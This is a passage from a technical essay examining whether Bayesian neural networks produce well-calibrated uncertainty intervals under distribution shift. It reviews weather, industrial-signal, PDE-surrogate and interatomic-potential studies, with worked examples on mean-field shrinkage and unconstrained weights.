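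That is a large claim for a network with four layers of 16 to 24 units, and none of the three premises fits this case well. Clare and colleagues gave every weight a standard Gaussian prior, which they describe as standard practice because it is mathematically convenient, rather than a prior chosen to match ocean dynamics. They used variational inference to approximate the posterior with Gaussians. They also expect that stronger winds over the Southern Ocean could create entirely new dynamical connections, which would be a conditional shift. The posterior over weights would not account for such a shift, because it describes only what the data left undetermined about the old relation.

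### BEAST, a Bayesian model of global weather

The most ambitious attempt to put the argument into practice is BEAST, a weather model that Kieckhefen and colleagues released in September 2026. They note that training can end in many different sets of weights, and that extreme events are rare or absent in the training data. They argue that weather models that generate an ensemble by feeding random noise into a network with fixed weights "neglect the uncertainty of the model itself" and so make overconfident forecasts. A distribution over the weights should correct this, and should help most with the rare events that are most important to forecast.

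BEAST takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the weather 12 and 24 hours later on a global grid with cells about 30 kilometres wide. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as input. Kieckhefen and colleagues trained the 700-million-parameter network with 983,350 updates of mean-field variational inference on hourly data from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.

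The main test compared BEAST's forecasts of 2022 weather with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and FGN, an ensemble model from Google DeepMind. It covered wind and temperature near the ground and about 1.5 kilometres up, 12 and 24 hours ahead. BEAST's skill was "competitive to superior", with "much better calibrated uncertainty estimates" as measured by the spread-skill ratio, and its forecasts stayed stable for up to ten days.

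The tests of BEAST also included three extreme events. The first two were a heat wave in southern Britain, France and Spain in August 2022 and a freeze in western and central Europe that December. BEAST forecast both several days ahead, with errors similar to or smaller than those of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. The third was Damien, a category 3 cyclone that struck Western Australia in February 2020. In a forecast started from data for 1 February, the average of 96 ensemble members followed the observed track out to sea and back to landfall, and the observed track stayed within the spread of the members.

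These results are strong for a Bayesian network of this size and show that mean-field inference at that scale can produce competitive forecasts. They provide much less evidence about whether the intervals remain reliable under shift.

### The source of BEAST's spread

The spread in BEAST's ensemble comes from both sampled weights and added noise. In each pass, the program draws 32 random numbers and uses them to rescale the signals between layers, which represents the chaotic part of the weather. Kieckhefen and colleagues note that this noise can produce an ensemble by itself. They report no experiment with either source switched off, so a good spread-skill ratio could come mostly from the noise, much as a good noise term hides missing epistemic uncertainty in familiar conditions.

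Kieckhefen and colleagues adapted their noise from FGN, which makes FGN an awkward example of a model that neglects its own uncertainty. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four FGN networks from separate random starts to represent epistemic uncertainty, and took 14 of the 56 ensemble members from each. Within each network, a draw of 32 random numbers shifts the weights, and training tunes the size of the shifts to minimise the CRPS. FGN therefore samples weights too, but Alet and colleagues say this sampling represents aleatoric uncertainty. FGN redraws the numbers at every six-hour step but uses the same network throughout a forecast. The 2022 comparison was in effect between mean-field inference and a deep ensemble of four networks, both with added noise. Kieckhefen and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their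 paper that FGN approximates Bayesian inference with a deep ensemble.

The choice of reference data probably favoured BEAST as well. Alet and colleagues trained FGN first on ERA5, then fine-tuned it on the analyses that ECMWF uses to start its operational forecasts, and evaluated it against those analyses. Kieckhefen and colleagues compared all three models with ERA5, which they had used to train BEAST. Any difference between ERA5 and the operational analyses therefore counts as forecast error for FGN but adds nothing to its spread, which lowers its spread-skill ratio. The effect should be largest at 12 and 24 hours, when true forecast errors are still small.

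Kieckhefen and colleagues plot the spread-skill ratios without listing the values, but the errors they list for different ensemble sizes allow a rough estimate. If the members are independent draws with variance σ², the squared error of the mean of M members exceeds that of an infinitely large ensemble by σ²/M. For the temperature two metres above the ground at 12 hours, the root mean squared error fell from 0.7507 degrees with 8 members to 0.7226 with 768. The squares of these errors differ by 0.0414, so

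σ² ≈ 0.0414 / (1/8 − 1/768) ≈ 0.33

That is a spread of 0.58 degrees against an error of 0.72, a ratio of about 0.80. The 24-hour errors give a ratio of about 0.83. BEAST may well be better calibrated than its rivals on this test, but its spread still seems nearly a fifth too small, unless a bias in the forecasts inflates the error.

The year 2022 was an easy test in one respect, because it came only three years after the training data ended and most of its weather had close precedents. It was a fair test of forecasting unseen days, but it did not test extrapolation to a much warmer climate, where other weather networks have failed.

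### Three events and a date

The heat wave and freeze comparisons measure accuracy rather than coverage. Kieckhefen and colleagues compared the mean of BEAST's ensemble with a single high-resolution forecast, and the mean has an advantage because it smooths out unpredictable details. In a large, perfectly calibrated ensemble with variance σ², the mean has an expected squared error of about σ², while any single member has 2σ². A single forecast from an equally good model therefore has a root mean squared error about 41% larger than the mean's, so matching or beating a single forecast on this measure is a modest achievement.

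Cyclone Damien is the only case in which the researchers compare the forecast spread with what happened, and one track falling inside the spread can't distinguish 95% coverage from 60%. Testing many more cyclones would help only if the researchers chose them by the conditions at the start of the forecast. If they choose events because the weather turned out extreme, even a perfectly calibrated forecast will miss more often than its nominal level implies.

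BEAST was almost certainly not trained on Damien, which formed in February 2020, so the cyclone was a genuine test. Kieckhefen and colleagues give the training period as 1979–2019 in one place and 1979–2020 in another, but the number of training steps fits the earlier end date. One pass through the data took 89,835 steps of four examples each, or 359,340 hourly examples. The years 1979 to 2019 contain 359,400 hours, and all of 2020 would have added 8,784. The missing 60 hours are probably times at the ends of the record that lack an earlier input or a later target.

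### Bayesian encoders for industrial signals

In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026), Toure, Pham and colleagues at McGill University and the electricity company Hydro-Québec do measure coverage, and on data from different machines. They built 17 encoders, networks that compress a stretch of a time series into a short list of numbers. They trained the encoders on generator sound, human movement, the torque on a turbine shaft at 45% of maximum power, and the oil temperature of an electrical transformer. For each new dataset, the program picks a few encoders, freezes their weight distributions, and trains a small network called a head to turn their output into a forecast of the next 96 time steps.

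They compared two Bayesian versions of this system against Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. One used mean-field inference. The other factored each weight matrix into two thin matrices and put independent Gaussians on their entries, which also saves memory. Many weights depend on the same entries, so their draws are correlated, which partly relaxes the independence assumption. The table gives averages over seven incoming datasets for nominal 90% intervals.

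| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage, in points | Average coverage | Average width | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact Bayesian | 3.15 | 90.5% | 1.77 | 0.390 |
| Full mean-field | 3.32 | 92.3% | 2.10 | 0.443 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.89 | 87.8% | 1.65 | 0.389 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.07 | 84.6% | 1.52 | 0.396 |

The first column is the fairest measure because too much coverage on one dataset can't cancel too little on another. Both Bayesian versions do best on this measure, although full mean-field inference has the widest intervals and the least accurate forecasts. The comparison covers only seven datasets and three random seeds, and Toure and colleagues call the calibration gains modest. At a nominal level of 70%, dropout had the average coverage closest to the target.

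Much of the coverage comes from the noise term in the head. A version with a single fixed set of weights had no epistemic uncertainty and still covered 82.6%, only two points less than the deep ensemble. In an earlier experiment without a noise term, the compact Bayesian version covered 80.6%, dropout 32.8% and the ensemble 24.6%. The Bayesian version's sampled forecasts spread much more widely, but these were credible intervals checked against noisy observations, so the difference doesn't show which spread was right.

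### How much shift the encoders faced

Six of the seven incoming datasets are physical or close to it: shaft torque at 10% and at 90% of maximum power, the oil temperature of a second transformer, generator vibration, a weather record and electricity consumption. The seventh records the electrical activity of muscles. The two torque datasets represent a kind of shift that engineers care about, where the same signal is measured under a different load. The weather record moves from machinery to wet-bulb temperature, which is more like switching to a different subject.

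But the complete forecaster was never tested on unfamiliar data. Toure and colleagues trained a new head on examples from each incoming dataset, including the actual future values, so the head learned the size of typical errors there before the test began. Only the encoders faced a shift. The experiment shows that Bayesian encoders can be reused with a new head trained on the new data. It doesn't show how reliable their intervals would be on a record-breaking day at a site in their original training data.

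Coverage varied between datasets even with a new head. In a related run that combined three compact Bayesian encoders instead of four, it ranged from 79% for the second transformer to 97% for generator vibration. The second transformer dataset was the one most like a training source, so similarity to the training data did not guarantee good coverage.

In a separate experiment without heads, Toure and colleagues tested whether the encoders' uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data. For three encoders, they measured how much the output varied between weight draws and divided this by the same quantity on the encoder's own source. Across eight datasets, this ratio had rank correlations of 0.93, 0.81 and 0.91 with a statistical distance based on each dataset's mean, spread, percentiles and autocorrelation. For the encoder trained on torque at 45% power, the ratio was 19 at 10% power, 144 at 90% power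 and 1,878 for electricity consumption.

For large departures, this is the widening that the theory predicts, but part of it may be simple arithmetic. In the straight-line example, the uncertainty from the slope grows in proportion to x, whatever makes x large. The torque encoder behaves similarly, with a ratio between 4.4 and 4.7 times the distance on each of the three most distant datasets. Because the distance depends on the raw size of the numbers, a change of units could produce the same rise in uncertainty, and unfamiliar data of ordinary size could go unnoticed. The torque encoder was slightly less uncertain about human movement than about torque, with a ratio of 0.96. The encoder trained on generator sound had ratios of 0.75 for torque and 0.78 for movement, and its ratio levelled off at around 3 on very distant datasets. Toure and colleagues also construct a tiny network whose uncertainty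 halves on inputs of the same size that point in a new direction.

The uncertainty was still useful for choosing between encoders. When the program picked the three with the lowest ratios, the forecast intervals covered 89.0% of outcomes, compared with 82.3% when it picked the three whose sources were statistically closest to the new data. Picking by ratio brought coverage nearer to 90% in all 21 paired runs, with slightly narrower intervals. Four encoders picked at random from the eight least uncertain did just as well, so the uncertainty could be used to exclude poor encoders but not to rank the good ones.

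Reconstruction is a harsher test because nothing was retrained. Toure and colleagues used the frozen encoders and their original decoders to reconstruct the incoming signals. On their own source datasets, the compact Bayesian encoders' 90% intervals had covered 72% to 89% of values. On the incoming datasets, coverage was 63% for the best selection and 29% to 56% for the others. The intervals had no noise term, which explains some of the shortfall on both kinds of data. The further drop on the incoming signals suggests that the spread of outputs across sampled weights did not grow as fast as the errors.

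## The view that approximate inference is at fault

Many researchers accept that an exact posterior would give wider intervals away from the training data, and blame the approximation when a real network's intervals stay narrow. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) argues this by comparing three methods in a region without observations, where mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout are overconfident but the more accurate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is not. If this diagnosis is right, more accurate inference should fix the intervals without changes to the prior or the network.

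The methods that need little compute have two main faults. Mean-field inference does not account for how a change in one weight can offset a change in another, and both it and dropout sample around a single solution when many fit the data equally well.

### Why mean-field inference comes out too narrow

Mean-field inference picks the independent Gaussians q that minimise the divergence from the posterior p:

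KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w|D)]

The divergence is an average over draws from q, so it is large when q often draws weights with very low posterior probability, but weights that are plausible under the posterior and that q never draws add almost nothing to it. The best q therefore tends to cover only part of the posterior.

For a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix Σ, the size of the shortfall has an exact formula. The part of the divergence that depends on vₖ, the variance q gives to weight k, is

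½ [(Σ⁻¹)ₖₖ vₖ − log vₖ]

and setting its derivative to zero gives vₖ = 1/(Σ⁻¹)ₖₖ. *Beyond prediction* (2015) shows that this value never exceeds the true variance, and equals it only if the weight is uncorrelated with all the others. It is the variance the weight would have if every other weight were held fixed.

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) found that for other posteriors, the variances shrink on average but not in every case. It also gives an example in which every variance is too small by a constant factor while the divergence per weight is arbitrarily close to zero. A user therefore can't rule out variances that are far too small by checking that training reduced the divergence.

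### Two weights that compensate for each other

Suppose a toy model of the power plant predicts the change in output as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is temperature and x₂ is humidity, both measured from their averages in comparable units. In the records, humidity always fell as much as temperature rose, so x₂ = −x₁. The records therefore constrain the difference between the weights but not their sum. With a prior variance of 1.9 for each weight, a noise variance of 1, and values of x₁ whose squares sum to 4.74, Bayes' rule gives each weight a posterior variance of 1 and the two weights a correlation of 0.9. If one weight is higher than expected, the other must be higher too for the model to fit the records.

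Mean-field inference drops the correlation and gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. On a hot, humid day the forecast adds the weights. Its true variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, the same as under the prior, because no record contains information about the sum. The approximation gives 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38, as though the data had removed nine tenths of the variance. On a hot, dry day the forecast subtracts the weights, and the approximation overstates the variance, giving 0.38 when the true value is 0.2.

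| Day (x₁, x₂) | True variance | Mean-field variance | Posterior inside the 95% credible interval | Coverage of the 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 99% | 96% |
| Hot and humid (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 46% | 71% |
| Very hot and humid (3, 3) | 34.2 | 3.42 | 46% | 51% |

The last column adds the noise. On the familiar hot, dry days, the prediction interval covers 96% of outcomes, so an ordinary test would show no problem. Coverage falls short only for combinations of inputs that are missing from the records, and the noise masks less of the shortfall as the inputs grow.

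Widening the Gaussians doesn't solve the problem. If each weight had its correct variance of 1 but the weights stayed independent, the credible interval for the hot, humid day would hold 84% of the posterior. The variance on hot, dry days would be 2 instead of 0.2, so the sampled models would no longer fit the records. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) likewise argue that a network can fit the data well and still be highly uncertain elsewhere only if changes in some weights cancel changes in others, which independent weights can't do. The example may also explain why full mean-field inference had the widest intervals in the industrial tests by Toure and colleagues, since its intervals tend to be too wide on data like the training data.

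### Gaps in the record

Foong and colleagues tested the effect on standard engineering datasets. For each input variable, they sorted the records by that variable, trained on the lowest and highest thirds, and tested on the middle third. On the datasets for building energy use and a ship's gas turbine, mean-field inference failed about as badly as a network with one fixed set of weights. The linearised Laplace approximation avoided this failure. It trains one network, uses the curvature of the posterior to estimate how the weights vary together, and treats the output as linear in the weights near that solution. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of weights.

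On the power-plant, protein and wine data, the network with fixed weights did about as well as the Bayesian methods, so removing a third of the range doesn't always create a hard test. The comparison used the log-likelihood of the test outcomes, which depends on both accuracy and uncertainty, and included no coverage figures.

For small networks the limitation is a theorem. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. If hidden unit i outputs hᵢ(x) and the output weights wᵢ are independent, then for fixed first-layer weights

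variance at x = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + constant

Each squared term is flat and then curves upward, so the sum is bowl-shaped and can't have a hump between two low points. Correlated weights would add terms that can be negative, and these could keep the variance low at the data and high in between.

Suppose the plant has records for winter and summer but none for spring, and the standard deviation of the forecast is 2 megawatts at both ends of the gap. Under Monte Carlo dropout, it can't exceed 2 megawatts anywhere between them, provided that dropout isn't applied to the inputs. Mean-field inference also randomises the first layer, which raises the limit to about 2.8 megawatts along the lines through the input space that the theorem covers. These limits hold for any prior or training procedure. When Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was applied to a network of the same design with 50 hidden units, the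 uncertainty widened in the gap, so Foong and colleagues attribute the failure to widen under the other two methods to the approximation.

The theorem is less relevant to a record-breaking day, because a bowl-shaped variance can still rise beyond the edge of the data. It also applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both methods can come as close as desired to any continuous mean and variance. But when they fitted deeper networks in the usual way, by minimising the divergence, similar overconfidence often remained. This suggests that the usual fitting doesn't reliably find the good approximations that exist in these networks.

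### Sampling around one solution

Even an approximation with all the right correlations will be too narrow if it covers only one of the solutions that fit the data. Suppose three groups of weights fit the plant's cool hours equally well and predict 428, 436 and 444 megawatts for the hot day. Within each group, the predictions have a standard deviation of 2. The law of total variance gives

total variance = 4 (within groups) + 42.7 (between groups) = 46.7

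or a standard deviation of 6.8. A method that samples one group perfectly reports 2. On the cool hours the three groups agree, the second term vanishes, and the omission doesn't show.

The usual divergence only slightly penalizes an approximation q that misses the other groups of solutions. If K equally probable solutions are well separated and q matches one of them exactly, the divergence is log K. Ignoring all but one of a million solutions therefore adds less than 14 nats, whereas a single Gaussian stretched over several would put most of its draws on poor weights between them. Some of the missing solutions don't matter because they are the same network with its units in a different order, but others make different predictions away from the data.

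Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness, because all its draws are variants of one trained network. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) says that dropout is better than having no uncertainty estimate, but that its random masks cover too little of the weight space to represent the posterior.

### Neural operators outside their training range

The best-known physical test of this explanation uses neural operators, networks that learn to solve an equation of physics. They take in quantities such as material properties or starting conditions and return the whole solution, often much faster than a conventional solver. Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, trained them on 400 solutions of the heat equation,

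∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x²

where u is temperature and the diffusivity k sets how fast heat spreads. In training, k lay between 1 and 5. In the hardest test it lay between 7 and 8. The equation stays the same, so this is pure extrapolation.

They compared an ensemble of ten networks with three methods that need less computation: Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation for the last layer only, and a single network that predicts its own variance. Each method gave a band of three standard deviations on either side of its prediction, which should contain nearly all true values. In the example they plot, only the ensemble's band contained the true solution. The ensemble's networks differed in their intermediate calculations for all inputs, but their last layers produced the same answer for familiar values of k and different answers for unfamiliar ones.

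The ensemble also scored 0.05 on a measure of how well uncertainty tracks error, while the other methods scored about 0.8. Zero is ideal, and values near 1 mean that the widths carry no information about the errors. The measure multiplies all of a method's widths by whatever factor makes them contain 95% of the errors, then compares the average width with the average error. Like a rank correlation, it therefore does not measure coverage.

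The results fit the idea that sampling one solution loses the uncertainty that matters, and deep ensembles also held up well in a 2019 comparison of image classifiers under shift. But Mouli and colleagues tested neither mean-field inference nor accurate posterior sampling, so they showed that disagreement among networks helps without showing that the exact posterior would have the right amount of it. They also proposed an alternative that takes less compute, a single network with several output layers that are pushed during training to have different weights. It matched and sometimes beat the ensemble's scores, even though nothing ties its spread to a posterior. They chose the strength of that push by a rule of thumb, making it as strong as possible without raising the error on familiar data by more than 10%.

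Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, predicted air pressure and velocity around cars, using 889 simulated designs and holding back 100 with unseen shapes. With Monte Carlo dropout throughout the network, the uncertainty bands for both quantities contained the true values at 78% of points. When they injected noise only into the first layer, which prepares the inputs for the rest of the network, this coverage rose to 95% and both bands were narrower.

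The first-layer method still samples around one trained solution, so its success is evidence against the idea that good coverage on new cases always requires several solutions. This evidence is limited because new shapes from the same collection of cars are a milder shift than a diffusivity well outside the training range, and because the car test included no ensemble. Song and colleagues also rescaled the bands using held-out data, and they warn that the rescaled bands may lose their coverage under severe shift. They did test an ensemble on fluid flow through porous material, but without a shift. The ensemble covered 99.8% of points with bands about a quarter narrower than those of ordinary dropout, which covered 99.0%.

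*Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) says that approximate Bayesian neural operators do not reliably detect distribution shift by themselves, and recommends a separate, physically meaningful measure of how far a new case lies from the training cases. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) estimates uncertainty from errors on held-out solutions instead of from a posterior, but its guarantee does not cover shifted cases.

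### When an ensemble is overconfident too

Ensembles can fail in the same way as the methods that need less computation. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, studied interatomic potentials, which calculate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. Engineers use them to simulate materials, and a simulation easily reaches arrangements that the training data lack. The reference forces came from quantum-mechanical calculations, so measurement noise can't explain the errors.

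They trained eight networks for each material and compared the standard deviation of the predicted forces with the errors. If the errors were Gaussian and the uncertainties correct, 90% of errors would lie within 1.64 standard deviations. The table gives the number of standard deviations needed to cover 90% of the errors.

| Material | Training data | Test data | Standard deviations needed for 90% of errors |
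|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | Simulations at 300–1,000 K | 300, 1,000 and 1,500 K | 14 |
| Liquid water | Lowest-energy quarter of arrangements | Higher-energy arrangements | 7.7 |
| Benzene molecule | Lowest-energy sixth of arrangements | Higher-energy arrangements | 1.4 |

The uncertainty was about ten times too small for aluminium and water but about right for benzene, even though the benzene test arrangements again had higher energies than any in training. The benzene networks had a different design from the other two, so the contrast could come from the design or the material. The aluminium figure also pools familiar and unfamiliar temperatures, so distribution shift can't account for all of that shortfall.

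A toy problem suggests why ensembles fail. Kahle and Zipoli trained small networks on ten points from a known curve for the energy of two atoms at different distances. Beyond the training distances, all eight networks left the true curve in nearly the same direction. They had started from different random weights but shared a design, which determined how they extrapolated. Networks that mixed several kinds of unit disagreed more and gave a better estimate of the error. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best, with the spread of its 100 draws rising sharply outside the range of the data and moderately in a sparse stretch within it.

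This supports the case against approximate inference and extends it to the method that did best on the heat equation, but the support is weak. Kahle and Zipoli judged the sampled networks by how their predictions looked on one curve and did not calculate coverage. They also used a "cold" posterior, which follows the data more closely than Bayes' rule prescribes, and a prior variance of 1,000 for every weight. The widening they liked depends partly on both settings. They left aluminium and water to future work because of the computation required.

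### Variational bagging

Researchers have since tried to make better approximations practical to compute. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, keep mean-field inference but run it many times. Each run uses a new dataset drawn at random from the original records, with repeats allowed, and the final posterior is the average of the results. Each fit still treats the weights as independent, but when the weights are correlated, the centres of their Gaussians move together across fits, so the average recovers the correlations that each fit discards. They proved that, with enough data, the averaged posterior's credible regions contain the best-fitting weights with at least the stated probability, even if the model's assumptions about the noise are wrong.

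They tested it on simulated regression problems with small networks, ten resampled datasets and more extreme noise than the networks assumed. Across six settings, 95% prediction intervals from ordinary mean-field inference covered between 92.9% and 93.8% of outcomes, and bagging raised this to between 94.6% and 95.7%. Both ranges describe coverage of the original data, so the test included no distribution shift or new observations. Mean-field coverage also fell only one or two percentage points short before bagging, as expected when noise makes up most of the interval.

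Bagging may not repair extrapolation, because the proof requires the data to carry some information about every combination of weights, and in the two-weight example they carry none about the sum. Every resampled dataset still consists of days on which heat and dryness went together. Every fit therefore centres the sum on the same prior mean, and the variance for a hot, humid day stays near 0.38 when it should be 3.8. Bagging may work better in a real network, because resampling can lead training to a different solution, but a deep ensemble improves for the same reason.

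### Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles

Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles address both faults. Sommer and colleagues first train a deep ensemble, usually of 12 networks, and then start a Markov chain from each network. The different starting points lead to different solutions, and each chain explores how the weights vary together around its solution. A chain moves through weight space at constant speed, steered by the gradient of the posterior and a little noise. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of settling and tuning, then 10,000 steps of sampling.

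Like other fast samplers, the method omits the accept-or-reject test, but it uses steps small enough to limit the resulting error. On the protein data, training the ensemble took 12 minutes and sampling added 20 minutes, compared with 153 minutes for the earlier method based on a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the root mean squared gap between coverage and nominal level, averaged over three random splits of each dataset.

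| Dataset | Deep ensemble | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Microcanonical Langevin Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete strength | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Building energy | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein structure | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

The new method clearly beats the deep ensemble on three datasets and is marginally worse on the other three. A smaller gap doesn't always mean less overconfidence. On the bicycle data, the ensemble's intervals were too wide, and sampling helped by narrowing them. The networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, and the chains had not fully converged by the usual diagnostic, although they mixed better than those of the older sampler.

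These tests involved no distribution shift, so they don't show whether better sampling would help under shift. Starting from 12 trained networks also doesn't remove a bias that all 12 share, like the one shared by the networks for the two-atom curve. Accurate sampling can't be a complete remedy, because the networks that Izmailov and colleagues sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still generalised poorly under shift.

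## The view that the prior and the model are at fault

A perfect sampler draws from whatever posterior the prior and the model imply. If either is wrong about conditions outside the training data, more accurate sampling only reproduces the mistake more closely. People who hold this view reject the coverage theorem's first premise, that the true process behaves like a random draw from the prior and the model. Their best-known evidence comes from Wilson and Izmailov, who had argued for trusting the uncertainty of these networks.

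### Accurate sampling and worse predictions

The study that ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 processors sampled the weights of a 20-layer network that classifies photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated photographs that people could still recognise, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate and the single network was 69% accurate.

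In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied smaller networks to explain the reversal. The table gives the accuracy of one of these networks, trained on clean images of handwritten digits.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Mean-field inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise added | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
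| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness changed | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes added | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Using too few draws can't explain these losses. When Izmailov and colleagues raised the number of draws from 100 to 1,200, accuracy rose by about one percentage point or less on most kinds of image and by three points on the striped ones.

### An input that never moved

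The cause turned out to be simple, and it applies to forecasting networks as well as image classifiers. Suppose the power plant can spray water into its intake air on very hot days, and one input to the network records the spray rate. The sprayers stayed off in every training hour, so the input was always zero. Whatever weight v multiplies it, the product is zero and the fit doesn't change. If the prior treats v as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule then gives

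p(v, other weights | D) = p(v) × p(other weights | D)

The posterior for v is the same as its prior. If that prior has a variance of 1 and the input moves to 3 on a hot day, each posterior draw adds 3v to the sum inside the network, a random term with a standard deviation of 3. Ordinary training, by contrast, usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Because the data don't constrain v, the penalty pushes it to zero and the network ignores the sprayers.

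In a linear model, the random terms cancel on average, so the interval widens but the central forecast does not move. Izmailov and colleagues prove that linear Bayesian models avoid the loss of accuracy for this reason. In a network, the random term passes through a nonlinear unit. For example, a ReLU unit whose familiar inputs sum to −1 should output zero. With the random term added, the sum is positive in 37% of draws, and the unit's average output is 0.76. Shifts like this in many units move the average forecast.

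The same problem arises whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation, even if no input is always zero. Heat and dryness had such a relation in the two-weight example, where the sum of the weights kept its full prior variance. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the digit images varied least. The noise greatly reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but had very little effect on that of ordinary training. When they added noise along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were about equally robust.

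The problem should be worse with short records, because their inputs vary in fewer directions. With 50 training images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. With 1,000 images, the two methods were equally accurate.

This is a problem for the case for trust, because Wilson and Izmailov rely on weights left unconstrained by the data to make sampled networks disagree in new conditions. Those weights widen the intervals, but they also make the predictions worse.

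### Why cruder approximations escape

In a deep ensemble, weight decay sets v close to zero in every member, so none reacts to the sprayers. Monte Carlo dropout only varies one such network, so v stays close to zero there too. Izmailov and colleagues found that even without weight decay, ordinary training is fairly robust if the weights start near zero, because the unused weights remain there.

Mean-field inference avoids this failure only in part. If an input was always zero in training, the approximation can give that input's weight the full prior distribution, and it then fails just as the exact posterior does. When the inputs were linearly related in other ways, it shrinks the spread of the weights, as in the two-weight example. This shrinkage protects accuracy here, although critics of approximate inference regard it as the fault to repair.

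This does not make the cruder methods better at expressing uncertainty. If every member of an ensemble ignores the sprayers, their predictions for the hot day agree because of that shared omission, not because of how the plant behaves.

### Lost accuracy and overconfidence

A method can lose accuracy under shift without becoming overconfident. Suppose the spray term enters the plant's forecast directly and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sampled weights add a variance of 9, so the predictive standard deviation is √(1 + 9) = 3.16 and the 95% interval extends 6.2 either way. If the sprayers make no difference to output, an interval of 1.96 either way would be enough. The Bayesian interval then contains practically every outcome but is about three times as wide as it needs to be.

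If the true effect of the sprayers is a random draw from the prior, the Bayesian network does better. Its interval covers 95% of outcomes, while the interval from the network that ignores the sprayers covers only 46%. We can't tell from the training data which case applies. A network is right to ignore the pixels at the edge of a digit image because they are irrelevant to the digit, but water in the intake air of a gas turbine can affect how the turbine runs.

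Izmailov and colleagues measured both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty on photographs with 18 kinds of corruption. On average, the Bayesian networks had better log-likelihood and calibration error than single networks trained in the ordinary way, although they were less accurate on many of the corruptions. They were worse than the single networks on both measures of uncertainty under the most severe pixelation and one kind of noise, and much worse than deep ensembles under heavy corruption in general. These results are strong evidence that exact inference can harm predictions, but the evidence on whether it makes them overconfident is mixed. The experiments did not include prediction intervals for a physical quantity.

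To repair the accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that depends on the training inputs:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never varied, Σ contributes nothing and the prior variance falls to ε, so the sampled networks ignore movement in that direction, as ordinarily trained networks do. With a convolutional network (a standard design for images), the new prior raised accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. It barely helped with brightness and fog, which shift all the pixels together. Another prior, designed for these shifts, keeps the sum of the weights in each first-layer filter close to zero.

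For a physical forecaster, the data-dependent prior may replace one failure with a worse one. With ε = 0.01, the spray term's standard deviation drops from 3 to 0.3, and the interval extends only 2.05 either way. If the sprayers' true effect has a variance of 1, coverage is 48%, hardly better than if the model ignored them. The prior encodes a belief that whatever did not vary in the record does not matter, which engineers have good reason to doubt on a record-breaking day.

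### A straight line with a curved truth

Free weights make intervals too wide when the novelty turns out to be harmless. A model that is too rigid has the opposite effect, and here the straight-line example becomes useful again. Keep its prior, its noise and its exact posterior, but let the true process contain an extra term:

y = wx + 0.1x² + noise

Suppose the 30 training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curve adds at most 0.1 to any outcome, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Even in a test for exactly this curve, the expected estimate of its size would be only a quarter of a standard error from zero, and reaching two standard errors would take about 2,000 readings. The curve also doesn't bias the estimate of the slope, because the inputs are symmetric around zero.

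| Input x | Size of the missing term | 95% interval, either way | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.05 | 95% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.55 | 72% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.23 | 12% |

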